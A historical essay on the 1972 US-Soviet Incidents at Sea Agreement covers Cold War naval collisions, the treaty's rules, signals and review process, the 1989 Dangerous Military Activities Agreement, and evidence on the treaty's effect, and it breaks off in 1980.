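# The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as a model for rules of conduct between rival militaries and between AI systems

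## Dangerous contact between the American and Soviet fleets before 1972

The Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) between the United States and the Soviet Union sets rules for how their warships and military aircraft should behave when they meet on or over the high seas. John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the commander of the Soviet Navy, signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972, and Russia later continued it. The agreement covers only behaviour at close quarters, such as signals, safe manoeuvring and mock attacks. It does not limit weapons or bar anyone from any part of the ocean. Writers on military AI have used it as a model for rules between rival forces' autonomous systems. How well it suits that purpose depends a good deal on how the two navies had behaved towards each other before they signed.

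### Daily contact

Any country's warships and military aircraft may operate outside territorial waters, and the two superpowers used that freedom to follow each other around. *Incidents at Sea* (Winkler and Warner, 2017) describes daily direct contact between their forces during the Cold War, some of it violent. Warner also signed the 1972 agreement.

For the first fifteen years the danger was mostly in the air. American aircraft flew photographic and electronic intelligence missions along the Soviet border and, for a time, inside it. Estimates of the dead vary. Winkler and Warner give a figure of more than a hundred aviators from both countries during the Truman and Eisenhower presidencies, while *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) cites a count of over 200 Americans alone.

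The Soviet Navy had been a coastal force, but Gorshkov built it up after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and it began to operate on the open ocean. Soviet intelligence ships and long-range Tu-95 aircraft began watching the Americans, as the Americans had long watched the Soviets. By 1966 this was routine. A pilot recalls in Air & Space Magazine's *Eye to Eye with a Bear* that when the carrier Forrestal left the Mediterranean for Virginia that March, the ship went on "Bear Watch" as soon as it cleared Gibraltar. "Bear" was NATO's name for the Tu-95.

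Much of the contact was observation, but some of it was harassment. Aircraft made low passes over ships, crews shone spotlights onto the other side's bridge, and both navies rehearsed attacks on each other. Captains also practised shouldering, using one ship's hull or course to force another off its path. Carriers were the favourite target because they have to hold a steady course into the wind to launch or recover aircraft, and a destroyer that crosses a carrier's bow can ruin the operation without firing anything. Bogart, reviewing *Incidents at Sea*, says Winkler lists some 250 adversarial encounters.

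### USS Walker and the Tu-16

The best-documented case began on 9 May 1967, when a Soviet destroyer started shadowing the carrier Hornet in the Sea of Japan. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings* (2016) gives an almost minute-by-minute account. On the first day the Soviet ship turned repeatedly towards USS Taylor, one of Hornet's escorts, and once came within 50 feet of it. The next morning USS Walker took over from Taylor in blocking the Soviet ship. Over two hours, an observer counted fourteen approaches to within 100 yards, four of them within 50 yards and two within 50 feet. At 11:06 the ships touched and rubbed along each other for about a minute. Nobody was hurt, but Walker lost a radio antenna and the Soviet ship's whaleboat was left dangling in the water.

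On 11 May a different Soviet destroyer tried to pass Walker, cut across its bow and was hit. This time the collision left holes in both ships above the waterline.

Within two minutes of the second collision, the Soviet ship signaled an accusation that Walker had broken the international rules of the road. Twenty minutes later, Walker replied that the Soviet ship had broken Rule 21 by failing to hold its course and speed. The ships had collided even though collision regulations already existed (the modern set, the COLREGs, dates from October 1972) and both captains knew them well enough to quote at each other. But those regulations were written on the assumption that both ships want to stay apart. When each captain wants the other to give way, both can exploit the right of way.

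Each side also took the other's actions as proof of intent. Walker's captain thought the ramming must have been deliberate because the Soviet message had come too fast to be spontaneous. Gorshkov told the newspaper Izvestia that the Americans must have planned the contact because Walker had lowered its fenders beforehand, though a careful captain would also do this if he expected to be hit. The House Republican leader, Gerald Ford, suggested giving captains guidance that included the use of their weapons. Gorshkov called this irresponsible and invited readers to imagine warships opening fire whenever they collided.

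For half a century, American accounts have probably misidentified the first destroyer to collide with Walker. Streifer and Sabitov (2020), in *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision*, argue that it was the Veskii and not, as the US Navy announced, the Besslednyi. Their main evidence is a memoir by Anatoly Sobolev, who commanded the Veskii and blamed Walker for the collision. His account of who was at fault may be unreliable, but he is unlikely to be wrong about which ship he commanded. Sobolev also explained that he was so close because intelligence officers aboard wanted photographs of Davidson, a new type of American escort, which required getting within 200 to 300 metres.

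The second case was deadlier. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16, the reconnaissance version of a twin-engined jet bomber, made several very low passes near the carrier Essex off Norway. According to Station HYPO's *The time a Soviet TU-16 (BADGER) bomber crashed into the sea* (2026), Commander Russ Dickens was waiting on the catapult in his aircraft when he looked up and saw the top ten feet of a tail fin with a red star pass ahead of him. The Aviationist's *That Time A Soviet Tu-16 Badger Crashed Into The Sea* (2016) reports that the bomber stalled after its last pass. It crashed into the sea, killing everyone aboard. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives records six deaths and Aviation Safety Network (2016) records three, though the latter warns that its information comes only from news, social media or unofficial sources.

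The Soviets lost a bomber beside the American carrier Essex, although no one had fired. Luckily, a camera aboard the carrier had filmed the bomber's passes. Without the film, Soviet commanders would have had little more than the Americans' word for how the loss happened.

Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, puts the Walker collisions two weeks before the Tu-16 crash, which would date them to May 1968, a year too late. The New York Times reported the first collision on its front page on 11 May 1967, Pravda printed the Soviet protest three days later, and USS Taylor's *The Walker Incident* provides the ship's deck logs for 9 to 12 May of that year.

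### Why a ban was not on offer

Neither government wanted the obvious remedy, which would have been to ban the shadowing of carriers, reconnaissance near the other side's fleet, and perhaps all warships in certain waters. Each valued the intelligence it was getting, and by the late 1960s, as Redden and Saunders point out, each side's collectors were exposed to harassment by the other. Both therefore wanted to make surveillance safer without ending it. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1970) records that a week after Moscow finally agreed to talks, a Soviet official complained to the American embassy about a reconnaissance aircraft over the Barents Sea.

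A *prohibition* forbids a weapon, a capability or a kind of use altogether. A *rule of conduct* governs how the parties behave during contact (distance, signals, notice, reporting) and leaves them free to be there and to keep their weapons. Some rules of conduct are worded like prohibitions. "Do not simulate attacks on ships" forbids an act, but a bomber's crew may still fly, carry missiles and observe the carrier.

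A *confidence-building measure* is an agreed exchange of information, notice or restraint meant to make rivals less likely to misread each other, without cutting their forces. Rules of conduct often serve this purpose, and the Federation of American Scientists classes INCSEA as a confidence-building measure. The agreement aims to prevent conflict that starts by accident, miscalculation or failed communication, and it does not limit the size or weaponry of the fleets.

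The last term is *bright line*, a threshold so clear that everyone can tell whether somebody has crossed it. The standard example is the use of nuclear weapons. No state has exploded one in war since August 1945. Any detonation in war would cross the line, whatever its yield, target or motive, and every government would know within hours.

Before 1972, no clear line separated harassment from attack at sea. Until it releases its weapons, a bomber carrying out an attack flies the same path as one rehearsing it. A destroyer 50 yards away is more alarming than one at 100 yards, but there is no specific distance at which a nuisance becomes an assault. Moss, a historian at the US Naval War College writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, asks at what point high-speed aircraft passes at deck level demonstrate hostile intent. The answer matters because American rules of engagement now oblige a commander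 to defend his ship once he sees such intent. Without a clear line between harassment and attack, the negotiators could only try to make harassment rarer and easier to interpret.

### The bargaining

The United States proposed talks in March 1968, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but Moscow did not accept. The Tu-16 crash two months later may have strengthened the case for talks. Incidents declined from late 1968 through 1969, which Redden and Saunders attribute partly to American statements of concern, and increased again in 1970 with Okean, a Soviet exercise involving over 200 vessels.

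On 9 November 1970 a Soviet destroyer crossed ahead of the British carrier Ark Royal in the eastern Mediterranean to disrupt its flying. The carrier hit the destroyer, throwing seven Soviet sailors overboard, and two of them died. The next day the Soviets accepted the American invitation to talks on safety at sea.

The collision probably hurried a decision that was already coming, since governments seldom settle overnight a question they have put off for two and a half years. During the talks, a Soviet interpreter privately told the Americans that naval leaders in Moscow worried about their young captains, some of whom lacked the maturity or ship-handling skill for maneuvering close to other ships far from home. Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation was probably the strongest motive on both sides, ahead of the new balance in surveillance and the general thaw in relations, though they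 acknowledge that the evidence does not allow a precise weighting.

They also cite two smaller Soviet motives from Winkler. The Soviet merchant fleet had grown faster than the navy's ability to protect it, so agreed norms gave it some cover against American harassment. A formal relationship with the US Navy would also bring the Soviet Navy prestige at home, where it competed with the other services for money. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, writes that negotiators on both sides wanted to keep a misstep by a ship's captain or aircrew at a tense moment from looking like an act of war.

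Before the talks, Washington considered with some care what it did not want to give away. In February, the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971) ordered a study of the talks that would cover "the military and intelligence factors" in particular. The first round took place in Moscow that October, the same week that President Nixon's visit to the Soviet Union was announced. Warner, who led the American delegation, came home with a provisional understanding that covered all the major US objectives.

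He had got it partly because the Soviets agreed to postpone the issue they cared about most, American aircraft flying close to Soviet aircraft. Warner's instructions did not let him discuss that. In *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, a memo to the national security adviser Henry Kissinger, Sonnenfeldt (1971) relayed Warner's warning that Moscow would withhold final approval until it won some concession on the issue in a second round. Sonnenfeldt favoured going ahead, provided that the American position protected "our operational and intelligence interests". A week later, in *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, Kissinger (1971) ordered a study of aircraft flying near other aircraft and near ships, due in early December.

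The second round of talks opened in Washington on 17 May 1972. Warner and Gorshkov signed the agreement eight days later at the Moscow summit, where the treaties on missile defences and strategic arms drew most of the attention. Under the agreement, pilots were to be cautious near the other side's aircraft as well as its ships.

The agreement set no minimum distances. The Soviets had wanted a fixed number of metres that ships and aircraft would keep from each other. This would have been a bright-line rule, under which coming any closer would be a violation whatever the captain intended. The US Navy insisted instead on general standards of safe conduct under the ordinary rules of the road. The Soviets gave way on the promise that the two sides could return to the question, and according to Moss, they had still not resolved it 45 years later.

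We can only partly infer why the Americans refused to set a minimum distance. Distances were harder to measure then; Moss notes that radar, GPS and good cameras now make a distance easy to establish and an infraction easy to document. Surveillance was probably a more important reason. If Sobolev needed to be within 200 or 300 metres to take a useful photograph, any safe minimum distance would have ended that kind of photography for both navies, and the American planning papers mention intelligence repeatedly. Without a set distance, "too close" remained a matter of judgement, to be argued over after the event.

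The other large gap is under water. INCSEA requires ships to show a signal when they are exercising with submerged submarines, but it sets no rules for how two submarines, or a submarine and the destroyer hunting it, should treat each other. The likely reason, again more inferred than documented, is that a submarine gives up most of its military value when it announces its position. Lights, flags and radio calls work between vessels that are in sight of each other and have no need to hide. Yet submarines may have been part of the trouble from the start. An hour before the first Walker collision, one of the task group's helicopters detected a possible submarine nearby, and the Naval Historical Foundation account raises the possibility that the Soviet destroyer was there to draw attention away from it.

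## How the agreement works, from the rules to the yearly review

INCSEA has ten short articles and took effect the day it was signed, according to the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas*. The early articles set rules for how captains and pilots behave near the other side's forces. The later ones set up ways for the two navies to warn each other in advance and to discuss incidents afterwards.

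### The rules for ships and aircraft

The agreement covers warships, naval auxiliaries and military aircraft. The best guide to its daily use is the U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), a standing instruction to the fleet. Under the instruction, the agreement applies to Navy, Marine Corps, Coast Guard, Air Force and Army units operating beyond the territorial sea, even when they serve under NATO command. It also binds Russian naval ships and auxiliaries, and the instruction expressly includes electronic reconnaissance ships, the vessels most likely to trail a carrier.

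Article II obliges commanders to observe the international collision regulations (COLREGs) strictly, in letter and spirit. The 1960 version of these regulations had been in force since 1 September 1965 (UK Foreign Office, 1966), so Article II probably added little to a captain's existing duties. Pedrozo thinks the two navies needed the article because the COLREGs did not take effect until July 1977, but that date applies only to the modern version. In practice, Article II let each navy take up a breach of the collision rules directly with the other under a treaty.

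When two ships are on crossing courses, the collision rules require the ship that has the other on its right to give way and avoid passing ahead. The other ship must hold its course and speed. A captain who wants to obstruct a carrier can therefore place his ship to the carrier's right and hold course and speed, so that the carrier must give way. The modern collision regulations (COLREGs) make this harder, since other ships generally have to keep out of the way of one that is launching or recovering aircraft. The U.S. Navy still accepts that the rules of the road do not fully account for surveillance, and that no internationally recognised rules of conduct exist for encounters between aircraft and ships or between two aircraft. Articles III and IV of the agreement supply some of the missing rules.

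*Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) sets out the treaty's clauses beside those of later agreements. Article III begins with a general duty for ships to remain "well clear to avoid risk of collision". A ship near the other side's formation (a group of ships that sail and manoeuvre together) must not hinder the formation's movements. Formations must not manoeuvre in the internationally recognised traffic lanes that separate merchant ships in busy waters.

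A ship conducting surveillance must stay far enough away to avoid a collision and must not carry out manoeuvres "embarrassing or endangering the ships under surveillance". "Embarrassing" is used here in its old nautical sense of hampering another ship's movement. By agreeing on how a surveillance ship should trail a carrier, both governments accepted that their ships would be followed, and neither could easily claim that trailing was itself an offence.

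Article III also bans ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side, launching objects towards passing ships, and shining lights onto a navigation bridge, where a searchlight can blind the officers steering the ship. Ships approaching a vessel that is launching or recovering aircraft, or replenishing at sea, must keep well clear and not hinder it. During replenishment, two vessels steam side by side, joined by hoses and cables, and cannot turn quickly.

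Article IV requires pilots to use the "greatest caution and prudence" in approaching the other side's ships and aircraft, especially ships conducting flying operations. It forbids them to simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near ships. The pilot of the Tu-16 that crashed beside the Essex would almost certainly have broken this article. But the article sets no minimum height, so a more careful pilot could fly past the same carrier and claim to have been prudent. Aircraft must also show navigation lights in darkness, and ships must signal before they launch or land aircraft.

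Article VI requires a side planning anything that might endanger ships or aircraft in flight, such as a missile firing, to broadcast a warning to all mariners and airmen. As a rule, the warning must go out at least three to five days ahead. Pedrozo points out that the worldwide systems for navigational and aeronautical warnings now call for such notices anyway. The warning gives the other navy time to keep its ships away or to send one to watch from a safe distance, but it doesn't give that navy a right to object.

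The two governments have changed the agreement twice. The first change, a protocol signed in Washington on 22 May 1973, took effect the same day, according to the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas, protocol to agreement* (1973). Each side promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships, including merchant and fishing vessels. Both governments have to tell their civilian ships about the agreement's provisions, but the agreement does not require those ships to use the special signals or do anything else. A trawler that blocks a warship therefore does not violate INCSEA, though it may violate the COLREGs.

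It is not always easy to tell which ships count as military. American naval auxiliaries, unlike Russian ones, fly no auxiliary flag, so a Russian captain has to recognise them by the blue and gold bands on their funnels. Commercial ships on charter to the US military carry only their owners' markings, and the protocol protects them as civilian vessels.

The second change was an exchange of diplomatic notes in 1998. The original title refers to the "high seas", while the Navy's title for the amended agreement refers to "waters outside the limits of the territorial sea", so the notes probably changed the wording. The modern law of the sea gives coastal states economic rights out to 200 nautical miles, and lawyers can argue over whether that zone still counts as high seas. The newer wording avoids that dispute because it covers all waters beyond the territorial sea.

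The notes may also explain why the sources differ on lasers and signal flares. The Navy's list of banned acts includes dangerous use of lasers, firing signal flares at ships or aircraft, and deliberate interference with communications. But Raynova reports that the clauses on lasers and signal rockets are missing from the American agreement and appear only in later ones that Moscow signed with other countries. She probably worked from the 1972 text. The Navy's instruction is better evidence of what American captains must obey today.

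### A shared vocabulary

In 1974 the two navies adopted a table of special signals to supplement the International Code of Signals, which all ships use. The table has about fifty entries, each a short group of letters and numbers with one fixed meaning. A captain can send them by signal flags, flashing light, Morse, semaphore or voice. He first sends the prefix YV1, spoken "Yankee Victor One", to show that the next groups come from a local code. Some signals also include a number for a distance, course, time or direction.

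| Signal | Meaning |
|---|---|
| UY1 – 120 | I am preparing to launch or recover aircraft on true course 120 |
| MH1 | Request you not cross my course ahead of me |
| RT9 – 6 | I shall cross astern at a distance of 600 metres |
| RU2 – 5 | I am beginning a port turn in approximately five minutes |
| SL2 | Request your course, speed and passing intention |
| PJ3 | Caution, I have a steering casualty |
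| UY10 | I am testing my gun systems |
| ZL1 | I have received and understood your signal |
| ZL3 | Your signal has been received but not understood |

Most of the signals announce an action that another captain could misread. A turning gun turret, for instance, could mean maintenance or a threat. A captain sends UY10 to show that it is a test, and a note in the table repeats the rule that an American captain must not point the gun at Russian ships or aircraft during the test. PJ3 is for a ship that swings towards another because its rudder has failed. Captains can also use a signal to propose practising the code with each other.

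Ships use radio with each other mainly as a backup, when visibility is poor or danger is imminent. They use channel 16, the ordinary bridge-to-bridge channel, or a high-frequency alternative. Aircraft make contact on 121.5 or 243.0 megahertz and can then move to a working frequency. The call signs are "U.S. Warship", "Russian Warship", "U.S. Aircraft" and "Russian Aircraft", so nobody needs to identify a particular vessel before calling it. Thirteen of the signals are marked for voice use with aircraft, because aircrews can hardly read flags as they fly past. Plain English is also allowed when safety requires it.

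Other countries have similar agreements with Moscow. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members with incidents-at-sea agreements, from the United States, which signed in 1972, to Turkey, which signed in 2004. The U.S. Navy lets its ships use the American-Russian signals when sailing in a NATO formation, but warns that allied navies' signal tables may differ.

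### One incident, from the bridge to the review

Suppose a Russian surveillance ship has been shadowing an American carrier for two days. It is about a mile ahead and to the right when the carrier prepares to turn into the wind and recover its aircraft.

The American carrier's captain first hoists YV1 and then UY1 – 120 to tell the Russians that he will recover aircraft on course 120. The Russian captain should answer ZL1 if he understands the signal, or ZL3 if he doesn't. The American then adds MH1, asking him not to cross ahead of the carrier. A cooperative captain might reply RT9 – 6, promising to pass 600 metres behind the carrier, which would end the incident.

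Instead the Russian ship turns left and heads across the carrier's bow. It has broken at least two clauses of Article III, those on surveillance ships and on ships recovering aircraft. If it also forces the carrier's escorts to change course, it has arguably hindered a formation too. Because a collision is possible, the carrier can use every means of communication at once. On channel 16 an officer calls "Russian Warship" three times, gives his own call sign and sends the request again in code. In a hurry, he might well leave out the prefix that the Navy's instruction requires, as the Navy's own sample call to a Russian aircraft does. He may also add a warning in plain English. The carrier slows and turns away, and the aircraft waiting to land have to circle. The Russian ship passes 300 yards ahead.

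A sailor should be filming throughout. The U.S. Navy considers clear video "by far the most convincing evidence of a violation" and wants part of the reporting ship in the foreground, so that a viewer can judge how close the other vessel was and how it was moving. Close-up pictures, which intelligence officers want, are of limited use here because they leave out the carrier. Wakes are useful because they show where each ship has just been. The video should also show the flag hoists, flashing-light messages and the Russian ship's name or hull number.

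The carrier's crew then sends a message report up the chain of command. They use a standard series of operational reports for most incidents and a more urgent series for incidents of national interest. They must send the message without waiting to assemble the film and charts. It needs to contain the signals exchanged and each ship's position, course, speed, bearing and range, because the Chief of Naval Operations, who heads the US Navy, may use it to raise the matter with the Russian naval attaché in Washington soon afterwards. Russia sends its complaints through the American naval attaché in Moscow.

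Under the instruction, these exchanges with the attaché "are not diplomatic protests and should not be characterized as such". The United States makes any protest separately, through diplomatic channels. Once Pravda had printed the Soviet protest over the Walker collisions, neither government could concede anything privately. An attaché, by contrast, can pass on an account of a bad manoeuvre, and perhaps return with an explanation, before ministers have taken positions on it.

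Within 15 working days the carrier must submit a detailed written report, built around a chronology of events that includes the signals sent and whether each side acknowledged them. The Navy suggests that someone record a spoken narrative during the encounter to help get the sequence right. The report must also reconstruct both ships' tracks, starting early enough to "answer probable questions". Here the obvious question is who turned first, because the Russians may argue that their ship was holding a steady course and the carrier turned towards it. A track that begins when the ships were 500 yards apart would not settle that. The report must also clear up any discrepancies with the first message, which the crew would have written in haste.

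Unless something about the operation needs protecting, the details of an incident normally stay unclassified, because officers will eventually show the evidence to the navy they are accusing. The fleet commander adds his own evaluation and keeps the records until he receives the results of the review that covers them.

When the Russians allege an American violation, the American units involved must report on their own conduct, and the fleet commander sends an evaluation to the Chief of Naval Operations. American commanders therefore have to examine the complaint before they meet the Russians who made it, and may find that their own captain was at fault.

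The process ends with a review meeting between the two navies, which Article IX requires at least once a year. Each side presents its cases, and the two discuss them using the written reports on alleged violations by both sides. The U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* gives Russian interceptions of American aircraft as one example of what comes up, and mentions a meeting that the Russian Navy hosted in Moscow on 8 June 2016. Relations between the delegations could be cordial. Winkler recalls that officers from both countries drank shots of vodka at the Naval Observatory in 2012 to mark the agreement's fortieth anniversary.

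Nobody at the review gives a verdict. In the carrier's case, the Americans would play their film and lay out the two tracks, and the Russians would give their captain's version. The Russian admirals might accept the complaint, dispute it or answer with one of their own. If they accept it, their own navy makes any correction, through new guidance or a reprimand that the Americans may never hear about. Likewise, the American Chief of Naval Operations analyses reports of possible violations by his own ships and issues guidance where he thinks it necessary.

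### The Dangerous Military Activities Agreement

INCSEA applies only at sea, outside territorial waters. In 1987 Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested a similar forum for confrontations on land and in territorial waters. A joint working group met six times between October 1988 and May 1989 and drafted an agreement modeled on INCSEA. Crowe and Mikhail Moiseev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, signed it in Moscow on 12 June 1989, and it took effect on 1 January 1990. The United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990) has the full text.

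The DMA Agreement covers four activities in peacetime, when the two sides' forces are close to each other. One is entering the other side's territory by mistake or in distress. The crew must keep trying to make contact, and the host must give instructions and what help it can. The crew then leaves or goes to a designated place, where the host must look after them, let them contact their attaché or consulate, and help them repair their equipment. The host must follow this procedure even if nobody has told it why they came.

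Another is using a laser in a way that could injure people or damage equipment. Anyone planning to do so near the other side must first try to notify them. Forces that think a laser is endangering them must immediately try to contact the other side and ask it to stop. The other side must then investigate and, if the laser could in fact do harm, switch it off.

The agreement also covers dangerously hampering the other side's forces in a "Special Caution Area". Either government can propose such an area, and the other can refuse. Once they agree, the two sides' forces in the area, including their task force commanders, must stay in contact with each other. Either side can later end the arrangement by giving notice.

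The fourth activity is interfering with command and control networks, the systems that carry orders and information to a side's forces and equipment. The agreement defines interference as anything that hampers, interrupts or limits those systems. Suppose a Soviet ship is testing a jammer near an American destroyer, and the destroyer loses radio contact with its helicopter in fog. Because this interference could cause harm, the American crew "may inform" the Soviet crew if they believe the Soviet ship is causing it. If the Soviet crew then establish that their activity is the cause, they "shall take expeditious measures to terminate the interference".

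The injured side may complain, and the other side must stop if it finds that it is responsible. The Soviets are best placed to check because they can see whether their own transmitter was on. The Americans do not have to prove anything, and the Soviets do not have to admit that they meant to jam anybody or explain what equipment they were using.

The "may" in this clause is weaker than the wording of the laser clause, which obliges the endangered side to try to make contact. The treaty gives no reason for the difference, but it is probably secrecy, since a crew that reports jamming also reveals that the jamming works and how quickly they noticed it. The drafters were also more cautious about networks in other ways. Neither side has to give advance notice of interference, and Article VI itself contains no duty to investigate a complaint, although a table of radio phrases annexed to the agreement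 includes an instruction for the recipient to do so.

The clause works best when the interference is an accident. A commander who is jamming on purpose can reply that he has checked and found nothing, and no outsider can inspect his equipment. The complaint can then go to a Joint Military Commission, which meets at least once a year to consider compliance, but the commission consists of the same two parties. The clause also does not cover an intruder who copies messages without disrupting the network, because that falls outside the agreement's definition of interference. Nor does it cover forces operating from far away, because it applies only to forces in proximity.

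### What the rules leave alone

INCSEA's flat bans forbid acts, such as aiming a gun at a passing ship. Arms control instead limits capabilities, for example by banning ships from carrying guns above a certain size, or uses, for example by banning them from ever firing first. INCSEA has no rules of either kind, and it does not settle when a captain may use force. A real missile launch might technically breach its ban on launching objects towards passing ships, but the annual review would be no use by then.

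INCSEA was one of nearly a dozen agreements signed at the Moscow summit, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*. At the same summit, on 26 May, Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol that counted modern submarine-launched ballistic missiles against a fixed national total, whatever type of submarine carried them (reproduced in Federation of American Scientists, 1972). To check compliance, each side had to find out how many missiles the other had, including those it would prefer to hide. By contrast, a captain who aims his guns at another ship does so in front of the people he is threatening, and they can film it. This is probably the main reason INCSEA could do without inspectors.

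Banning mock attacks also makes real danger easier to recognise. A captain who sees a missile launcher turn towards him learns little if crews routinely aim at each other, but he has good reason to worry if they normally do not. The rule cannot stop somebody who has decided to attack, and it may alarm a nervous captain more when a crew breaks it by mistake. That is one reason the table has a signal for testing guns.

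INCSEA sets no penalties and creates no court. If a navy loses an argument at the annual review, the other side can only complain again, protest through diplomats or retaliate at sea.

The agreement also doesn't set fixed distances, because the US Navy refused them in the negotiations. The treaty did create a committee to consider "the practical workability of concrete fixed distances" within six months of signature. The Federation of American Scientists traces the 1973 protocol to the first meeting of the agreement's consultative committee, so the early talks produced protection for civilian ships but left the question of distances open. In practice, signals partly substitute for fixed distances. A captain can announce how close he will come to another ship's side, or at what distance he will cross behind it, and this binds him only in the sense that he chose the distance and others heard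 him announce it. The other crew can then measure whether he kept to it.

A submarine has duties under INCSEA only while it is on the surface. The table includes a signal for a submarine about to dive and another for one about to surface within two miles. The articles also depend on a commander who can read signals and be held responsible for the ship, which leaves a gap for vessels with nobody aboard.

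INCSEA does not cover territorial waters. The DMA Agreement does, but its procedures for entering the other side's territory deal with crews who arrive by accident or in distress. They offer little help when a warship enters on purpose because its government believes it has the right to. International law allows ships "innocent passage" through territorial waters, meaning passage that does not threaten the coastal state. In a statement attached to the DMA Agreement, the two governments declared that the agreement did not affect this right for warships, but they did not settle where or on what conditions a warship could exercise it.

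## The case that agreed procedure restrained the two navies

INCSEA has no penalties and no arbiter, so anyone who credits it with restraining the two navies has to explain why they kept to it. Many American officers and historians do credit it. Sean Lynn-Jones titled a 1985 article in International Security "A Quiet Success for Arms Control". John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's Secretary of the Navy, said at a 1983 news conference that the agreement had "worked very well". He explained that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual review, "and those practices stopped". Winkler, the agreement's main historian, quotes these remarks.

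Lehman is a fairly good witness. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996), he built up a fleet of almost 600 ships while Congress was alarmed about the Soviet Navy, so he had little reason to judge it leniently. He also admitted that both sides had complaints. The Soviets disliked how American pilots joined up on their bombers near American exercises, and the US Navy changed its procedures. But in the remarks Winkler quotes, Lehman names no Soviet practice that stopped, so it is impossible to check whether any resumed.

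Two years later, according to the Federation of American Scientists, Lehman said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, likewise writes that incidents "dropped off substantially" in the agreement's first decade, though neither he nor Lehman gives a number.

### A hundred incidents a year, then forty

Pedrozo writes that two years after the agreement took effect, incidents had fallen from one hundred to forty a year. He also writes that INCSEA "all but eliminated" unsafe flying and ship handling between the two forces. That fits poorly with forty incidents a year, which is almost one a week.

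Pedrozo took the figures from a 2009 article about confrontations in the South China Sea by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral. McVadon wrote it some 35 years after the decline he describes. Pedrozo cites the same article for the Walker collisions but dates them a year late, an error that may be his own rather than McVadon's. Someone, most likely in the US Navy, must have compiled the figures in the 1970s, but Pedrozo cites no document from that decade.

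He also doesn't say what counted as an incident. Winkler's book lists some 250 adversarial encounters. At a hundred a year, the two navies would have reached that total in two and a half years, so the yearly figures must include many minor events that Winkler left out. The definition may also have changed in 1972. Before then there were no INCSEA articles to break, so an "incident" was whatever a captain thought worth reporting. Afterwards the Navy had a list of banned acts, and a clerk who counted only breaches of that list would get a lower total even if captains behaved as before.

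The other missing figure is how often the two navies met. If their ships met half as often in 1974 as in 1972, a fall from 100 incidents to 40 would mean that the risk in each meeting had dropped by only a fifth. If they met 50 percent more often, the same fall would mean that the risk had dropped by nearly three quarters.

Contact probably fell in some places and rose in others. In Moss's article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler blames the incidents of the 1960s partly on the Vietnam War, which brought American and Soviet ships close together. American forces left that war in early 1973, within the two years that the count covers. Meanwhile the Soviet Navy was becoming more ambitious. At the 1996 colloquium that the Naval History and Heritage Command published, Mary Glantz of Temple University counted 37 articles on purely naval topics in the Soviet General Staff's closed journal in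 the eight years or so after 1972, against 33 in the previous fourteen. These articles reflect what Soviet strategists were thinking about and are only a rough guide to how many ships they sent to sea.

The starting year also affects how much improvement a count shows. Incidents fell in late 1968 and 1969 without any agreement, then rose in 1970. A count that starts from the 1970 peak would probably have shown some improvement even if Warner and Gorshkov had signed nothing.

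The fall in incidents is probably real, since officials and historians with different biases all report one. But the 60 per cent figure is too poorly documented to measure what the agreement achieved.

### The eastern Mediterranean in October 1973

The agreement's first big test came in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and both superpowers sent ships to the eastern Mediterranean in support of their allies. INCSEA was 17 months old, and the two navies had held one annual review, five months earlier. According to Pedrozo, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships deployed to the area and no serious incident occurred between them, "thanks in part to INCSEA".

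Redden and Saunders explain that a crowd of warships is dangerous because a clash between two ships could draw in others nearby before anyone ashore understood what had happened. With nearly 150 warships in the area, a collision like the ones in the Sea of Japan might have spread this way. In the air incidents of the 1940s and 1950s, leaders had time to think because the incidents usually involved a few aircraft in known places, and ground controllers commanded the pilots throughout.

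Still, this was one crisis that lasted a few weeks. "Serious" is a loose word, so close passes and mock attacks that hurt nobody may still have occurred. Captains in a crisis also have a strong reason to avoid starting a war, with or without agreed signals. Pedrozo's source is a 1998 article by Charles Meconis that argued for confidence-building with China, so a success story helped Meconis's argument. Pedrozo gives the agreement only part of the credit, and even that is hard to prove. The episode does show that the agreement and a severe naval crisis could coexist.

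### After détente

INCSEA was signed in 1972, during détente, when relations between Washington and Moscow were improving. Better relations could explain both the agreement and the two navies' better behaviour. If so, the good behaviour should have ended when détente did. The best available test is the six years after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979.

In the spring of 1980 the US Navy sent USS Harlan County, a tank landing ship, to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The Americans alleged that Soviet ships and aircraft violated INCSEA six times between 11 and 18 April. Navy officials in Washington protested to the Soviet naval attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin. Two more incidents followed on 20 and 26 April. One ship had reported eight incidents in 16 days, a fifth of the yearly total Pedrozo gives for the mid-1970s. Annual counts evidently depend a good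 deal on where a navy sends its ships.

The annual review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the Chief of Naval Operations, considered postponing it. Civilians in the Pentagon had already considered delaying it or moving it to neutral Vienna because of Afghanistan. On 29 April Vice Admiral S. R. Foley recommended that they approve a 90-day postponement if Hayward asked for one.

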